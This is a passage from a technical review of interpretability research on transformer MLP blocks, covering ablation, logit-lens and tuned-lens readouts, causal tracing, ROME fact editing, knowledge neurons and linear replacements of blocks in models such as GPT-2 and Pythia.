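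The mixture-of-experts block could also solve the task with little help from attention. With attention frozen at random values, every design still learned to add 7 perfectly, and did so with the MLP block frozen instead. The architecture therefore changed which component did the addition, even though either could have done it.

Smithline and Mascioli's counting task shows why freezing and ablation can lead to different conclusions. Models had to count how often each token appeared in a list of ten, and every design reached at least 94% accuracy with either part frozen. But removing the MLP output from normally trained models reduced accuracy to between 9% and 12% for all designs. Freezing a part tests whether the rest of the model can learn to work around it, while ablation tests whether a trained model already relies on it.

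These experiments show where the work happens, but not whether it is storage or generic compute. Adding 7 to a digit is a general operation, but a block could also store it as ten pairs, such as 0→7 and 1→8. When Smithline and Mascioli excluded numbers ending in 3 or more from training, every design scored 0% on those numbers. We would expect this if the models had learned case by case, but the excluded numbers were also the only ones in which adding 7 produces a carry, so the models had no chance to learn carrying.

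Gating made the computation inside the MLP block harder to see, but didn't move it into attention. On addition modulo 113, where totals wrap around after 112, small transformers represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies. A neuron's strongest frequency accounted for an average of 34% of its variation in ordinary blocks and 17% in gated blocks. The waves were still present in gated blocks, but as combinations of many neurons. Most recent language models use gated blocks, so a study that examines one neuron at a time could miss such structure.

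### How far the results extend to language models

Nguyen and colleagues exchanged weights only in one-layer models. Their 12-layer models followed similar trends in capacity and learning speed, but this doesn't show that the deeper models divide the work between attention and MLP blocks in the same way. In a deeper model, later heads use the output of earlier MLP blocks, and later MLP blocks use the output of those heads. Old MLP weights would have to fit new attention weights at every layer, so a failed exchange would be weaker evidence about where the content was stored.

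The training data also differ from language. Random bits can only be memorised, and long sums are too numerous to memorise, so each task largely determines whether the model memorises. Language combines arbitrary facts with regularities that apply to many of them. Nguyen and colleagues list their focus on random sequences as a limitation and suggest testing data with controlled amounts of structure, where memorising would compete with learning reusable patterns.

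Even in small models, the evidence doesn't always support the view that MLP blocks are the main store of content. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) studies grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and later learns to generalise. It tests the idea that MLP blocks memorise the examples and attention then takes over. In all 12 runs, attention already contributed more than the MLP blocks to performance on the training examples during the memorising phase, by an average of 0.33 bits per example. The paper notes that the MLP blocks may still contain memorised information.

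Language models provide comparable evidence. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), ablating one attention head in the first layer of a smaller model left only 5 of 64 memorised sequences extractable in one category and 1 of 64 in another. The sequences may still have been stored elsewhere, since a head that carries the cue for retrieval can be as necessary as the weights that store the answer. Nguyen and colleagues' models also failed without attention, although their MLP weights held at least some of the content.

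Smithline and Mascioli don't claim that the size of their effect carries over to large language models, many of which use mixtures of experts. Their main comparison held the total number of parameters constant, whereas research on scaling such models usually holds computation per token constant. When they held computation per token constant with gated experts, each expert became as wide as an ordinary gated block, and accuracy without the MLP output fell from 41.7% to 18.3%.

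## Reading MLP outputs as words in the vocabulary

When a language model is trained on ordinary text, nobody knows in advance what a particular MLP block had to memorise. Vocabulary readout is a way to look for this content that takes little compute. It multiplies a vector from inside the model by the output matrix and lists the words with the highest scores. The vector can be a single neuron's output vector, a whole MLP output or the residual stream, and a top-scoring word means something different in each case.

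### From a vector to a list of words

A toy model has vectors of length three and a vocabulary of two words, Paris = (1,0,0) and Rome = (0,1,0). A word's score is the dot product of its vector with the vector being read. The vector (2,1,5) gives Paris a score of 2 and Rome a score of 1. The 5 affects neither score because both words have 0 in the third position.

A neuron's output vector is its column of W_out, which is the same for every prompt, so one can read it without running the model. If the column is (2,-1,3), the readout ranks Paris above Rome. On a prompt where the neuron's activation is 0.5, it adds 1 to Paris's score and subtracts 0.5 from Rome's. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write this as

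`contribution to word w = m_i · (e_w · v_i)`

where e_w is the word's vector, v_i is the neuron's output vector and m_i is its activation. Only m_i depends on the prompt. Because the softmax is exponential, a contribution of 1 multiplies a word's odds against an unaffected word by about 2.7.

A negative activation reverses the neuron's ranking of vocabulary words. ReLU rules this out and GELU allows only slightly negative values, but a gated block multiplies the activation by W_up x, which can have either sign. A neuron whose top word is "Paris" may therefore suppress "Paris" on some prompts, and we can't tell which ones from the readout of its column.

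An MLP block's output on one prompt is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so its top word may not be the top word of any neuron. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to "Paris" and 2 to "city", and another adds 3 to "Rome" and 2 to "city". The block's top word is then "city", with a score of 4.

Applying the readout to the residual stream is known as the logit lens (logits are the scores before the softmax). A pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, introduced it in 2020. It applies the model's final step to the stream after an intermediate layer:

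`LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W_U`

Here h is the stream, W_U is the output matrix and LayerNorm is the normalisation the model applies before W_U. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) say in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this is equivalent to zeroing out everything the remaining layers would add. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions move fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer.

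The residual stream contains what every earlier component has written, so "Paris" may rank first after layer 8 even if an earlier layer put it there. Comparing readings from before and after a block helps show what that block changed. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) takes readings just before each attention layer and just before each MLP block to find where models counting characters suppress the correct count.

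### Direct logit attribution and normalisation

Direct logit attribution divides a word's final score among the components that wrote to the stream, using the split into terms from the first section. Suppose attention writes (1,0,0) and an MLP block writes (2,1,0). The final vector is (3,1,0), so Paris scores 3, with 1 from attention and 2 from the MLP block. Dividing the difference between two words' scores is often more useful, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Rome scores 1, so Paris leads by 2, and attention and the MLP block each contribute 1 to that lead.

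Normalisation complicates the split because, in simplified form, it divides the final vector by its length, which depends on all the components together. One therefore has to compute the length once, from the complete vector, and divide every component's output by that length.

Suppose the other components write (10,0,0) and the MLP block adds (0,0.1,0). The sum has length about 10, and dividing by that length means the block contributes about 0.01 to Rome while the other components contribute about 1 to Paris. Normalising the block's output by itself gives (0,1,0), so the block appears to favour Rome as strongly as the other components favour Paris.

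Actual layer normalisation also subtracts the vector's mean and applies a learned scale and shift. Geva and colleagues (2022) leave normalisation out of their main analysis and report that their findings hold when they include it. Direct logit attribution treats the vector's length as fixed, even when it uses the correct value. Removing a component changes that length and so rescales all the others, which is one reason a component's score can differ from the effect of removing it.

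### What Geva and colleagues measured

In 2020, Geva and colleagues tested their key-value account on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They started with the keys, retrieving the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that most activated each of ten neurons per layer. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as text ending in "substitutes". Later layers had more patterns based on meaning, such as text about television shows.

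These patterns describe only the strongest activations. On a typical input, 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons were active, so the average neuron is active on at least a tenth of inputs. The training text has over 100 million tokens, and a neuron's 25 strongest examples may be poor evidence of what it does on the rest.

Geva and colleagues then read each neuron's output vector as a prediction of the next word. If a neuron stores a link from a text pattern to the next word, its top prediction should match the word that followed the text that activated it most strongly. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11, the match rate rose to 3.5%, nearly 9,000 times the rate expected from random guessing with a vocabulary of about 270,000 words, though most neurons still failed the test. The lower layers may arrange their vectors differently from the output matrix, as Geva and colleagues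 suggest, or their neurons may do something other than predict the next word.

The clearest matches look like stored habits of phrasing, which are content in the weights but not facts about the world. One neuron in layer 15 had "part" as its top word, and "part" was the next word in 92% of its 50 strongest examples, including one that ended with "owing in large". This resembles the link from q to # that Chen and colleagues found in their small model.

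The top words of individual neurons were also poor predictors of the block's output. In every layer, the block's top word differed from the top words of all its neurons on at least 68% of inputs. When a neuron's top word did match the block's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time. The block's top word seldom became the residual stream's top word. The stream's top word usually stayed the same, and when it changed, the new one was mostly a word that neither the stream nor the block had ranked first.

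The 2022 study looked at the top 30 words for each neuron instead of only the first. It used the same 16-layer model and a 12-layer GPT-2, and annotators marked any pattern that at least four of the 30 words shared. For one GPT-2 neuron, the list included "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi". The annotators did the same for random vectors and for whole MLP outputs.

| Vector | Top words that fit a pattern, GPT-2 | Top words that fit a pattern, 16-layer model |
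|---|---|---|
| Neuron output vectors | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole MLP outputs | 11.8% | 19.7% |
| Whole MLP outputs, counting common words and punctuation as patterns | 46% | 39.4% |

Single neurons did clearly better than random vectors in both early and late layers. Whole outputs did worse than random vectors unless common words and punctuation counted as a pattern. This is a problem for the storage account, because later layers receive the whole output, not the separate neurons. Geva and colleagues think the neuron figures are too low, because some patterns take specialist knowledge to spot.

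The readable neurons also fit each account only in part. A neuron that promotes words for food and drink holds some content but no particular answer, and it could serve every task whose answers are foods.

The 2020 study had suggested that a block might suppress the leading word in the stream's ranking. To test this in the 2022 study, Geva and colleagues examined the ten largest neuron contributions each time the ranking changed. In a 24-layer GPT-2, when a block moved the model's eventual answer into first place, those ten neurons added 1.3 each to its score on average, and the strongest added 8.5. When a block displaced the leading word, the neurons' average contribution to that word's score was 0.1. Blocks therefore seem to change the ranking mostly by raising other words' scores, although in the last few layers some large contributions lowered the leading word's score.

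One experiment tested the readouts by fixing at 3 the activations of ten GPT-2 neurons whose top words were safe and polite. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while GPT-2 became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The neurons therefore push the output in the direction their words suggest, but the experiment doesn't show when the model would activate them by itself.

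McCormick's blog post *Patterns and Messages* gives an example closer to a stored association, a GPT-2 neuron whose input weights resemble the vector for "baseball" and whose output vector resembles the vector for "player". He found that far fewer output vectors than input vectors were readable. The closest matches were often very common or very rare words, so he filtered those words out, which may have discarded some meaningful matches.

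### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoders

Many researchers now study sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning, whereas a neuron may have several. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the features are easier to interpret than neurons.

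In one test, a language model summarised the texts on which a feature or neuron was active, then used the summary to predict its activity on new text. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, autoencoder features scored 0.782 and neurons scored 0.710. When Ye and colleagues kept only the ten most active neurons at each position, the neurons scored 0.772. However, neurons with random weights scored 0.679, so much of the score doesn't depend on anything the model learned.

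One of the researchers also judged 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features without knowing which was which. Eight neurons and nine features represented a recognisable concept, while 36 neurons and 35 features had no clear pattern. The 2020 study found patterns for every neuron, but its annotators counted three similar texts out of 25 as a pattern.

Ye and colleagues also examined a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate an MLP block using sparse features. They found no close counterpart among the block's neurons for 66% of the transcoder's features, and no close counterpart among the features for 41% of the neurons. The transcoder may have split neurons into simpler parts or learned features that the block doesn't contain, and the comparison doesn't show which. Either way, a list of what the block stores depends on whether one counts neurons or features.

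These scores measure how well we can describe when a neuron or feature is active, not which words it makes more likely. High scores also don't guarantee control over the model. Another test in the same benchmark tries to edit one attribute of an entity, such as the capital of Japan, by changing a few features or neurons. The success scores were close to zero, at 0.002 for autoencoder features and 0.012 for neurons.

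### A missed answer and a false alarm

Suppose an MLP block in the toy model writes (0,0,1) on a prompt about the capital of France. The readout of this vector scores both Paris and Rome 0. A neuron in a later layer reads the third coordinate and writes (1,0,0), so the final vector is (1,0,1) and the model outputs "Paris". Direct logit attribution assigns all of Paris's score to the later layer. But removing the earlier block makes the final vector (0,0,0), so Paris and Rome tie at 0.

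The zeros are compatible with both accounts of the earlier block. The third coordinate might mean "the capital of France", in which case the block may have retrieved a stored fact and the later neuron only converts it into a word. Or it might mean "the subject is France", in which case the later neuron stores the link to Paris.

A real model has far more tokens than dimensions (50,257 and 768 in the smallest GPT-2), so almost any direction changes some tokens' scores. If the logit lens missed an answer, it would therefore still produce a list of words, but they would look unrelated. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes something similar for function vectors drawn from attention heads, which can steer the model towards a task even when the logit lens can't decode the answer.

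For the false alarm, suppose attention writes (2,0,0) and an MLP block that repeats its input adds another (2,0,0). The block's readout is Paris 2 and Rome 0, and direct logit attribution splits Paris's final score of 4 equally between attention and the block. But the block stores neither city, since it would have favoured Rome if attention had written (0,2,0).

Normalisation makes the error worse. Dividing by length turns both (2,0,0) and (4,0,0) into (1,0,0), so removing the block would not change any probability, yet the block still receives half the credit for the answer.

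We can distinguish this block from one that supplies the answer by editing the input. Suppose attention writes (2,0,1), where the third coordinate now stands for France. If we set the first coordinate (Paris) to zero and run the block again, the repeating block writes (0,0,1), while a block that converts France into Paris still writes (2,0,0). In a real model, the input might also encode "Paris" in a form that the output matrix doesn't map to that word, so this edit may not remove all the information about Paris.

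The logit lens has the same two weaknesses. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks highest at layer 10, and that they may rely on information that never appears as a top word.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) found that on questions designed to invite common misconceptions, correct and incorrect answers began to rise at the same layer. That layer seems to be where the model starts promoting possible answers, whether or not they are true. So the right answer first appearing at a layer does not show that the layer retrieves the fact.

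Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa, a method that favours words whose probability grows between an earlier layer and the last one. DoLa is based on the assumption that later layers add factual knowledge. With DoLa, two of the ten models became more accurate at choosing the single correct answer, five showed no difference and three became less accurate.

### Outputs that later components erase

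Direct logit attribution also gives misleading results when a component's output doesn't last until the final layer. For example, in GELU-4L, a small four-layer transformer, one attention head in the first layer writes a direction that stays in the residual stream through the second layer. Six heads in the third layer then write roughly the opposite direction, consistently cancelling about 90% of the first head's output across 300 prompts. Subtracting that output from what the six heads copy mostly stopped the cancellation, so they were responding to the first head.

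Direct logit attribution still makes the first head appear to promote particular words. After "I went to university at Michigan", the model's top prediction is "State", and the head appears to support it. But feeding the head unrelated text of the same length didn't change its apparent support, so that support can't have depended on "Michigan". Most of what the head seemed to contribute was later cancelled. Across roughly 30,000 positions, its apparent effect on the model's top two words had a correlation of -0.716 with the effect of what the six heads wrote in response.

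In the toy model, this is like one component writing (2,0,0) and a later one writing (-2,0,0). The sum is still correct, but anyone who looks only at the first component would see support for Paris that never reaches the output. The first component may still matter, because components in between can use its output before the later one cancels it.

Attention heads do all the writing and erasing in this example, so it doesn't show how often models erase MLP outputs. But MLP outputs enter the same residual stream, and those from early layers are followed by the most components that could cancel them.

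### Tuned and other corrected readouts

Belrose and colleagues found that the plain logit lens fails on several models. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top word in more than half of the layers was often the input word. It was also biased. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average word probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

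Their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

`TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)`

The matrix A and the vector b convert the layer's vectors into the form that the final layer uses. Belrose and colleagues train A and b so that the readout matches the model's final prediction, while keeping the model fixed. The tuned lens predicted the next word much better than the logit lens and had much less bias.

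*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) found that a learned linear lens had an accuracy of 0.30 to 0.36 in the middle layers, compared with about 0.05 to 0.08 for the plain lens. With the learned lens, the first visible sign of a circuit that turns "best" into "worst" appeared six layers earlier. A claim that an MLP block in a particular layer is the first to produce an answer may therefore depend on the lens.

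The tuned lens can handle the case missed above. If A maps (0,0,1) to (1,0,0), the readout of the earlier block's output shows "Paris". But in the model, the later layer makes this conversion, and the lens has learned to make it too. Because A is trained to match the final prediction, it can learn any roughly linear step of the later layers, including an offset from countries to capitals. "Paris" in a tuned readout might therefore mean only that the vector contains "France".

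Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. They found the directions that most affected the lens's output and removed them from the model's residual stream. Removing them also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. This is good evidence that the model uses the information, but it doesn't show which layer turns it into the answer.

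*Steerable but Not Decodable* limits the problem by using a diagonal A, which can rescale each coordinate but can't move information between them. Such a lens can't learn to convert countries into capitals unless the model already stores both in the same coordinates. It would still miss the (0,0,1) in the toy model.

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input coordinate on each output coordinate. The lens averages the effect of small changes in layer ℓ on the final layer, at the same position and later ones, over 1,000 prompts. It then uses the average, J_ℓ, in place of the remaining layers:

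`lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))`

If the later neuron in the toy model is active in half the cases, J turns (0,0,1) into (0.5,0,1), and the readout favours Paris. The Jacobian lens is less likely than the tuned lens to pick up mere correlations, because it measures the effect of changing a vector rather than learning which final predictions tend to accompany it. But it still includes the average effect of the later layers, so it can't show which layer supplied the link between France and Paris.

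The Jacobian lens can find words the model may say later, not just the next one. This makes it more useful at a token such as "France", where the next word is unlikely to be "Paris" even if the model has already retrieved the capital. Its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic version covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

### What a readout supports

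Each readout below needs an experiment in which the later layers recompute their outputs, since a readout by itself leaves out how they respond.

| Readout | What it supports | Causal check |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron's output vector favours "Paris" | The neuron directly raises "Paris" when its activation is positive | Set its activation to zero on prompts about France and on unrelated prompts, and compare the damage |
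| A whole MLP output favours "Paris" | The block directly favours "Paris" on this prompt, but may be repeating its input | Delete "Paris" from the block's input and see whether the block still writes it; then remove the block's output and see whether the answer changes |
| A whole MLP output favours no relevant word | The block has little direct effect on "Paris", but later layers may still depend on it | Replace the output with the one from a prompt about Italy and see whether the answer changes |
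| Only a tuned or Jacobian lens shows "Paris" | The vector contains something that later layers tend to turn into "Paris" | Make the same replacement with the later MLP outputs held fixed; if the answer no longer changes, the effect depends on those later blocks |

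## Removing, restoring and editing MLP blocks in language models

A readout shows what an MLP block writes but not how the later layers respond. To test that, researchers remove or restore a block's output, or edit its weights, and let the rest of the model run. Much of the case for storage in language models goes back to Meng, Bau and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They used causal tracing to find the components that carry a fact, then rewrote facts by editing a single MLP block.

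### Causal tracing

Causal tracing compares three runs of the same prompt. In the clean run, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The corrupted run adds random noise to the subject's token vectors before the first layer, which usually makes the model lose the answer. The third run repeats the corrupted one but puts back an internal vector from the clean run. The gain is that vector's indirect effect:

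`P(Seattle | noise, vector restored) - P(Seattle | noise)`

If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.90 to 0.05 and restoring an MLP output raises it to 0.35, that output has an indirect effect of 0.30.

Averaged across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers at the subject's last token ("Needle") recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

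Meng and colleagues then restored the residual stream at "Needle" while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring it in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring it in higher layers worked about as well as before. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not have this effect. A clean vector in a low layer therefore helps only if the middle MLP blocks can process it. Meng and colleagues concluded that these blocks take in a subject and output what the model has memorised about it, and that attention heads in higher layers then copy this information to the end of the prompt.

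At "Needle", the model hasn't yet processed "is in downtown", so the blocks can't be responding to the question and must be adding information about the Space Needle in general. This fits the storage account, but a generic block that moves every landmark's vector towards its city would produce the same trace. The restored vector may also only identify the Space Needle clearly, leaving later layers to find the city.

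### Rewriting a fact in one block

To test the storage account more directly, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes only the output matrix of one MLP block, W_out. Suppose we want the model to believe that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME first computes a key k*, the block's neuron activations at "Needle", averaged over random text placed before the name. It then searches for a value v*, an output vector that makes the whole model answer "Paris" without changing much else about how it describes the Space Needle. Finally, it changes the matrix so that k* produces v*:

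`W_new = W_out + u (C⁻¹ k*)^T`

`u = (v* - W_out k*) / ((C⁻¹ k*)^T k*)`

C summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, and its inverse reduces the change at neurons that are active for many subjects. If C is the identity matrix and keys have length 1, another subject whose key has a dot product of 0.1 with k* receives a tenth of the change.

On 10,000 question-answering records, ROME raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the statement to be edited from 22.2% to 99.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited statement is weak evidence of how the model stores facts. Fine-tuning did much worse on paraphrases, at 47.2%. Meng and colleagues put more weight on CounterFact, their own set of false statements. They report that ROME's edits there carried over to new phrasings and left other subjects alone, while other methods fell short on one or the other.

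### Where tracing points and where editing works

If facts sit where tracing points, then editing a fact there should work better than editing it elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this fact by fact on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They took 652 facts that the model already knew, edited each with ROME at nine different layers, and measured how much of the possible gain each edit achieved:

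`rewrite score = (p_after - p_before) / (1 - p_before)`

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.10 to 0.91 scores 0.9.

Edits at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, had an average rewrite score of 99%, and edits at every other tested layer except the last averaged more than 96%. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing, but edits inside that range still succeeded. At layer 6, edits were slightly worse when tracing effects were stronger (a correlation of -0.13), and at most layers the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

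These percentages need some care, because edits that nearly always succeed leave little variation to explain, and much of that variation probably comes from the failures at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues report the same result for other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. They also designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, in which the edited model must give the true answer despite noise in the subject. Tracing did predict success on this task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

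The finding undermines the use of successful edits to confirm where a fact is stored, but it doesn't show that facts lie outside MLP blocks. Hase and colleagues still consider tracing a reasonable way to localise information, and Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP block could hold any given fact. Tracing is also less precise than a peak at one layer suggests, since in practice it restores several neighbouring MLP outputs at once (five in Hase and colleagues' main experiments). Some editing studies no longer use tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026) edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL by applying ROME to its software's default layer.

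### Why a successful edit doesn't locate the old fact

A small example shows how an edit can succeed in a block that never held the fact. The generic block from the section on theory has one neuron with activation ReLU(x_capital), which writes an offset o that turns any country's vector into its capital's. We can add a second neuron with activation ReLU(x_France) and a value of zero. On prompts about capitals, the key is then (1,1) for France and (1,0) for every other country.

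To make the capital of France Rome, ROME must change the block's output for France by Rome - Paris. If C comes from these same prompts, the formula puts the whole change on the second neuron, because the first is active for every country. The block then writes o + Rome - Paris for France, which produces "Rome", and still writes o for Poland, which produces "Warsaw". The edit is specific to France and would survive rephrasing. But the block held no country-capital pairs before the edit, and it now holds only the exception that ROME added.

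An edit can also override a fact stored elsewhere. If another layer adds 3 to the score of "Paris" and the edited block adds 5 to the score of "Rome", the model answers "Rome", but the old association remains intact. ROME's search for v* makes this likely because it accepts any output that changes the final answer, whatever the other layers contribute. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes a ROME edit as a simple matrix added to the original one, with a structure that can help identify the edited layer. The edit erases nothing, since subtracting that matrix would restore the old behaviour exactly.

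Successful edits show that an MLP block can hold a fact in a form the rest of the model can use. To show that it held the original fact before the edit, an experimenter would have to remove something from the block and find that the model could no longer recall that fact but could still recall similar ones.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) looked for facts in individual neurons of BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. They used integrated gradients, which raises a neuron's activation in small steps and adds up the effects on the answer. Hase and colleagues describe the follow-up check, in which amplifying the selected neurons should strengthen the fact and suppressing them should weaken it. Like an edit, this shows that the neurons influence the answer, but not that they store the fact.

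Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, applied the same method to the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small and reached the opposite conclusion. For each of 20 factual prompts, he took the 20 neurons with the highest scores. Eight neurons each made the top 20 on 16 to 19 of the prompts, whereas neurons that stored facts should differ from one fact to another. Setting each prompt's 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, and lowered it noticeably on only one prompt. Balogh calls these neurons routing infrastructure. They push the output towards common words such as "the", and removing them lets through a factual signal that attention has already delivered.

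The result resembles Chen and colleagues' finding that truncating MLP weights in Pythia-1B made "Spain" more likely relative to "the". In both cases, an MLP block seems to promote a habitual continuation over a factual one. Such habits are also stored content, so the experiment is evidence only against these neurons storing facts.

Balogh also added up the contributions of the remaining neurons, about 3,040, and read the total as words. The correct answer reached the top ten on 18 of 160 prompts. The readout did well where the context left few options, ranking "second" first after "300,000 km per", and badly for arbitrary associations. It ranked "Paris" 6,092nd for France, and none of the 15 capitals reached the top ten. No layers follow this block, so no later layer could decode an answer that the readout missed. This is fairly good evidence that the last block doesn't supply capitals by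 itself.

There is much less evidence for MLP blocks in general. The neuron-removal experiments used only 20 prompts and one layer of the smallest GPT-2, and Balogh leaves open whether the original neurons in BERT store facts. He also suggests that ROME changes routing rather than stored facts, but the editing experiments above used middle layers and larger models. His description of the remaining neurons as an opaque database is also compatible with storage.

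### The recall pathway and amplification

If attention delivers the fact to the last token, something must have supplied it earlier. Meng and colleagues attribute this to an MLP block at the subject. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced recall through both attention and MLP blocks. According to Balogh's summary, they found that MLP blocks in the middle layers promote correct attributes. Balogh accepts this and proposes that the role of MLP blocks depends on depth, with middle blocks promoting answers that are still forming and the last block correcting a nearly finished prediction. When he ablated attention heads, the correct answer lost 1.4 points, a drop expected under both his account and the recall pathway.

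A sceptic can reply that promoting an answer doesn't mean supplying it, since a block might just amplify an answer already in the stream. But a block can amplify an answer and store an association at the same time. Consider a neuron that writes "Paris" and has the activation

`ReLU(x_France + x_Paris - 1)`

The MLP block adds nothing unless "Paris" is already present in its input, so it looks like an amplifier on ordinary prompts. But it responds to "Paris" only when "France" is also present, so its weights contain that pair.

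| Already in the stream | A block that repeats its input | The neuron above |
|---|---|---|
| France and Paris | Strengthens Paris | Strengthens Paris |
| Italy and Paris | Strengthens Paris | Does nothing |
| France only | Adds no support for Paris | Does nothing |

Only the middle row distinguishes them, and testing it requires putting a wrong answer into the residual stream. Balogh's removals and readouts used prompts with their correct subjects. They show that the last block depends on the information attention brings in, but they don't rule out that stored associations determine which candidates the block strengthens.

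### Athletes and their sports

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied the association between athletes and their sports, which no general rule could supply. They reduced part of a pretrained language model to five MLP blocks, in layers 2 to 6. The input is the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, and the output is a representation of American football, baseball or basketball. On a filtered set of athletes, the five blocks gave the right sport 86% of the time.

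Attention's role here is to bring the first name to the position of the surname. The blocks then have to combine the two, because neither name is enough. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but this says nothing about a Michael Duncan. A linear function f can't respect the difference, since it always satisfies

`f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)`

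The task therefore needs the blocks' nonlinearity as well as some record of who plays which sport. This is among the best evidence for storage in MLP blocks from the experiments in this section, although the name vectors may already contain hints about the sport.

The team tried to explain how the five blocks work and says it mostly failed. One hypothesis was that individual neurons each recognise a full name and write out everything the model knows about that person. If so, the blocks should work in parallel, but cutting the connections between them did considerable damage. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person, but across nine facts about Michael Jordan, a neuron's importance for one fact was almost unrelated to its importance for another. The only exception was a pair of facts whose answers were both years.

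The other hypothesis was that early blocks scramble each pair of names into a distinctive code, which later blocks look up. If early blocks only scrambled names, they would process known and unknown names alike, and their output would reveal nothing about the sport. But MLP outputs were larger for known names, and a simple classifier could read the sport from the stream with an accuracy that rose gradually across layers, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. A partial version, in which early layers scramble names but also start to identify the sport, fits most of the evidence, though the team considers it very hard to falsify.

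One neuron in layer 5 was easier to interpret. It is more active for baseball players than for other athletes, and replacing its activation with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Its input weights partly match the direction that represents baseball, so it amplifies what earlier layers have found. When the team removed that overlap and two related directions, the neuron's score for telling baseball players apart fell only from 88.7% to 83%, where 50% is chance. It therefore seems to do some of the lookup itself, combining amplification with storage. It also responds to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in the heading "External Links".

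The failure to explain the blocks isn't evidence against storage. Garcia and colleagues' construction spreads every fact over all the neurons, and a trained model that did something similar would have few neurons that could be interpreted individually. But the failure does limit what experimenters can predict, because nobody could list which neurons to remove to erase the facts about one athlete and keep those about the others.

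### Binary routing and linear replacements

Other experiments test how complicated an MLP block's computation is, regardless of what it stores. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) again studied the last block of GPT-2 Small and found seven neurons that are active on most tokens and an eighth that is active mainly when they are not. Over 500,000 tokens, the eighth neuron and one of the seven were active together 18,259 times, compared with about 44,200 expected if they were independent. An untrained model had no comparable pattern.

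The pattern predicts how much the block matters. Removing the block raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 43.3% where the seven neurons were inactive and by 10.1% where all seven were active. Balogh describes this as binary routing because whether neurons were on or off predicted which tokens needed nonlinear processing as well as their exact activations did. The exact activations were better at predicting the size of the correction. In *Darkness Visible*, he adds that setting the eighth neuron to zero barely changes perplexity, so that neuron indicates which state the block is in but doesn't control it.

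Storage is compatible with on-off behaviour. The neuron that writes "Paris" when it detects both "France" and "capital" is either on or off. Binary routing describes when a block makes a large change, and either a lookup table or a general procedure could follow that pattern.

In a third study, Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced one MLP block at a time with the single matrix, plus a constant, that best imitated it. Such a replacement can't switch neurons on and off. He tested six models and measured how much perplexity rose:

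| Model | Cheapest block to replace | Most expensive block tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513.2% |

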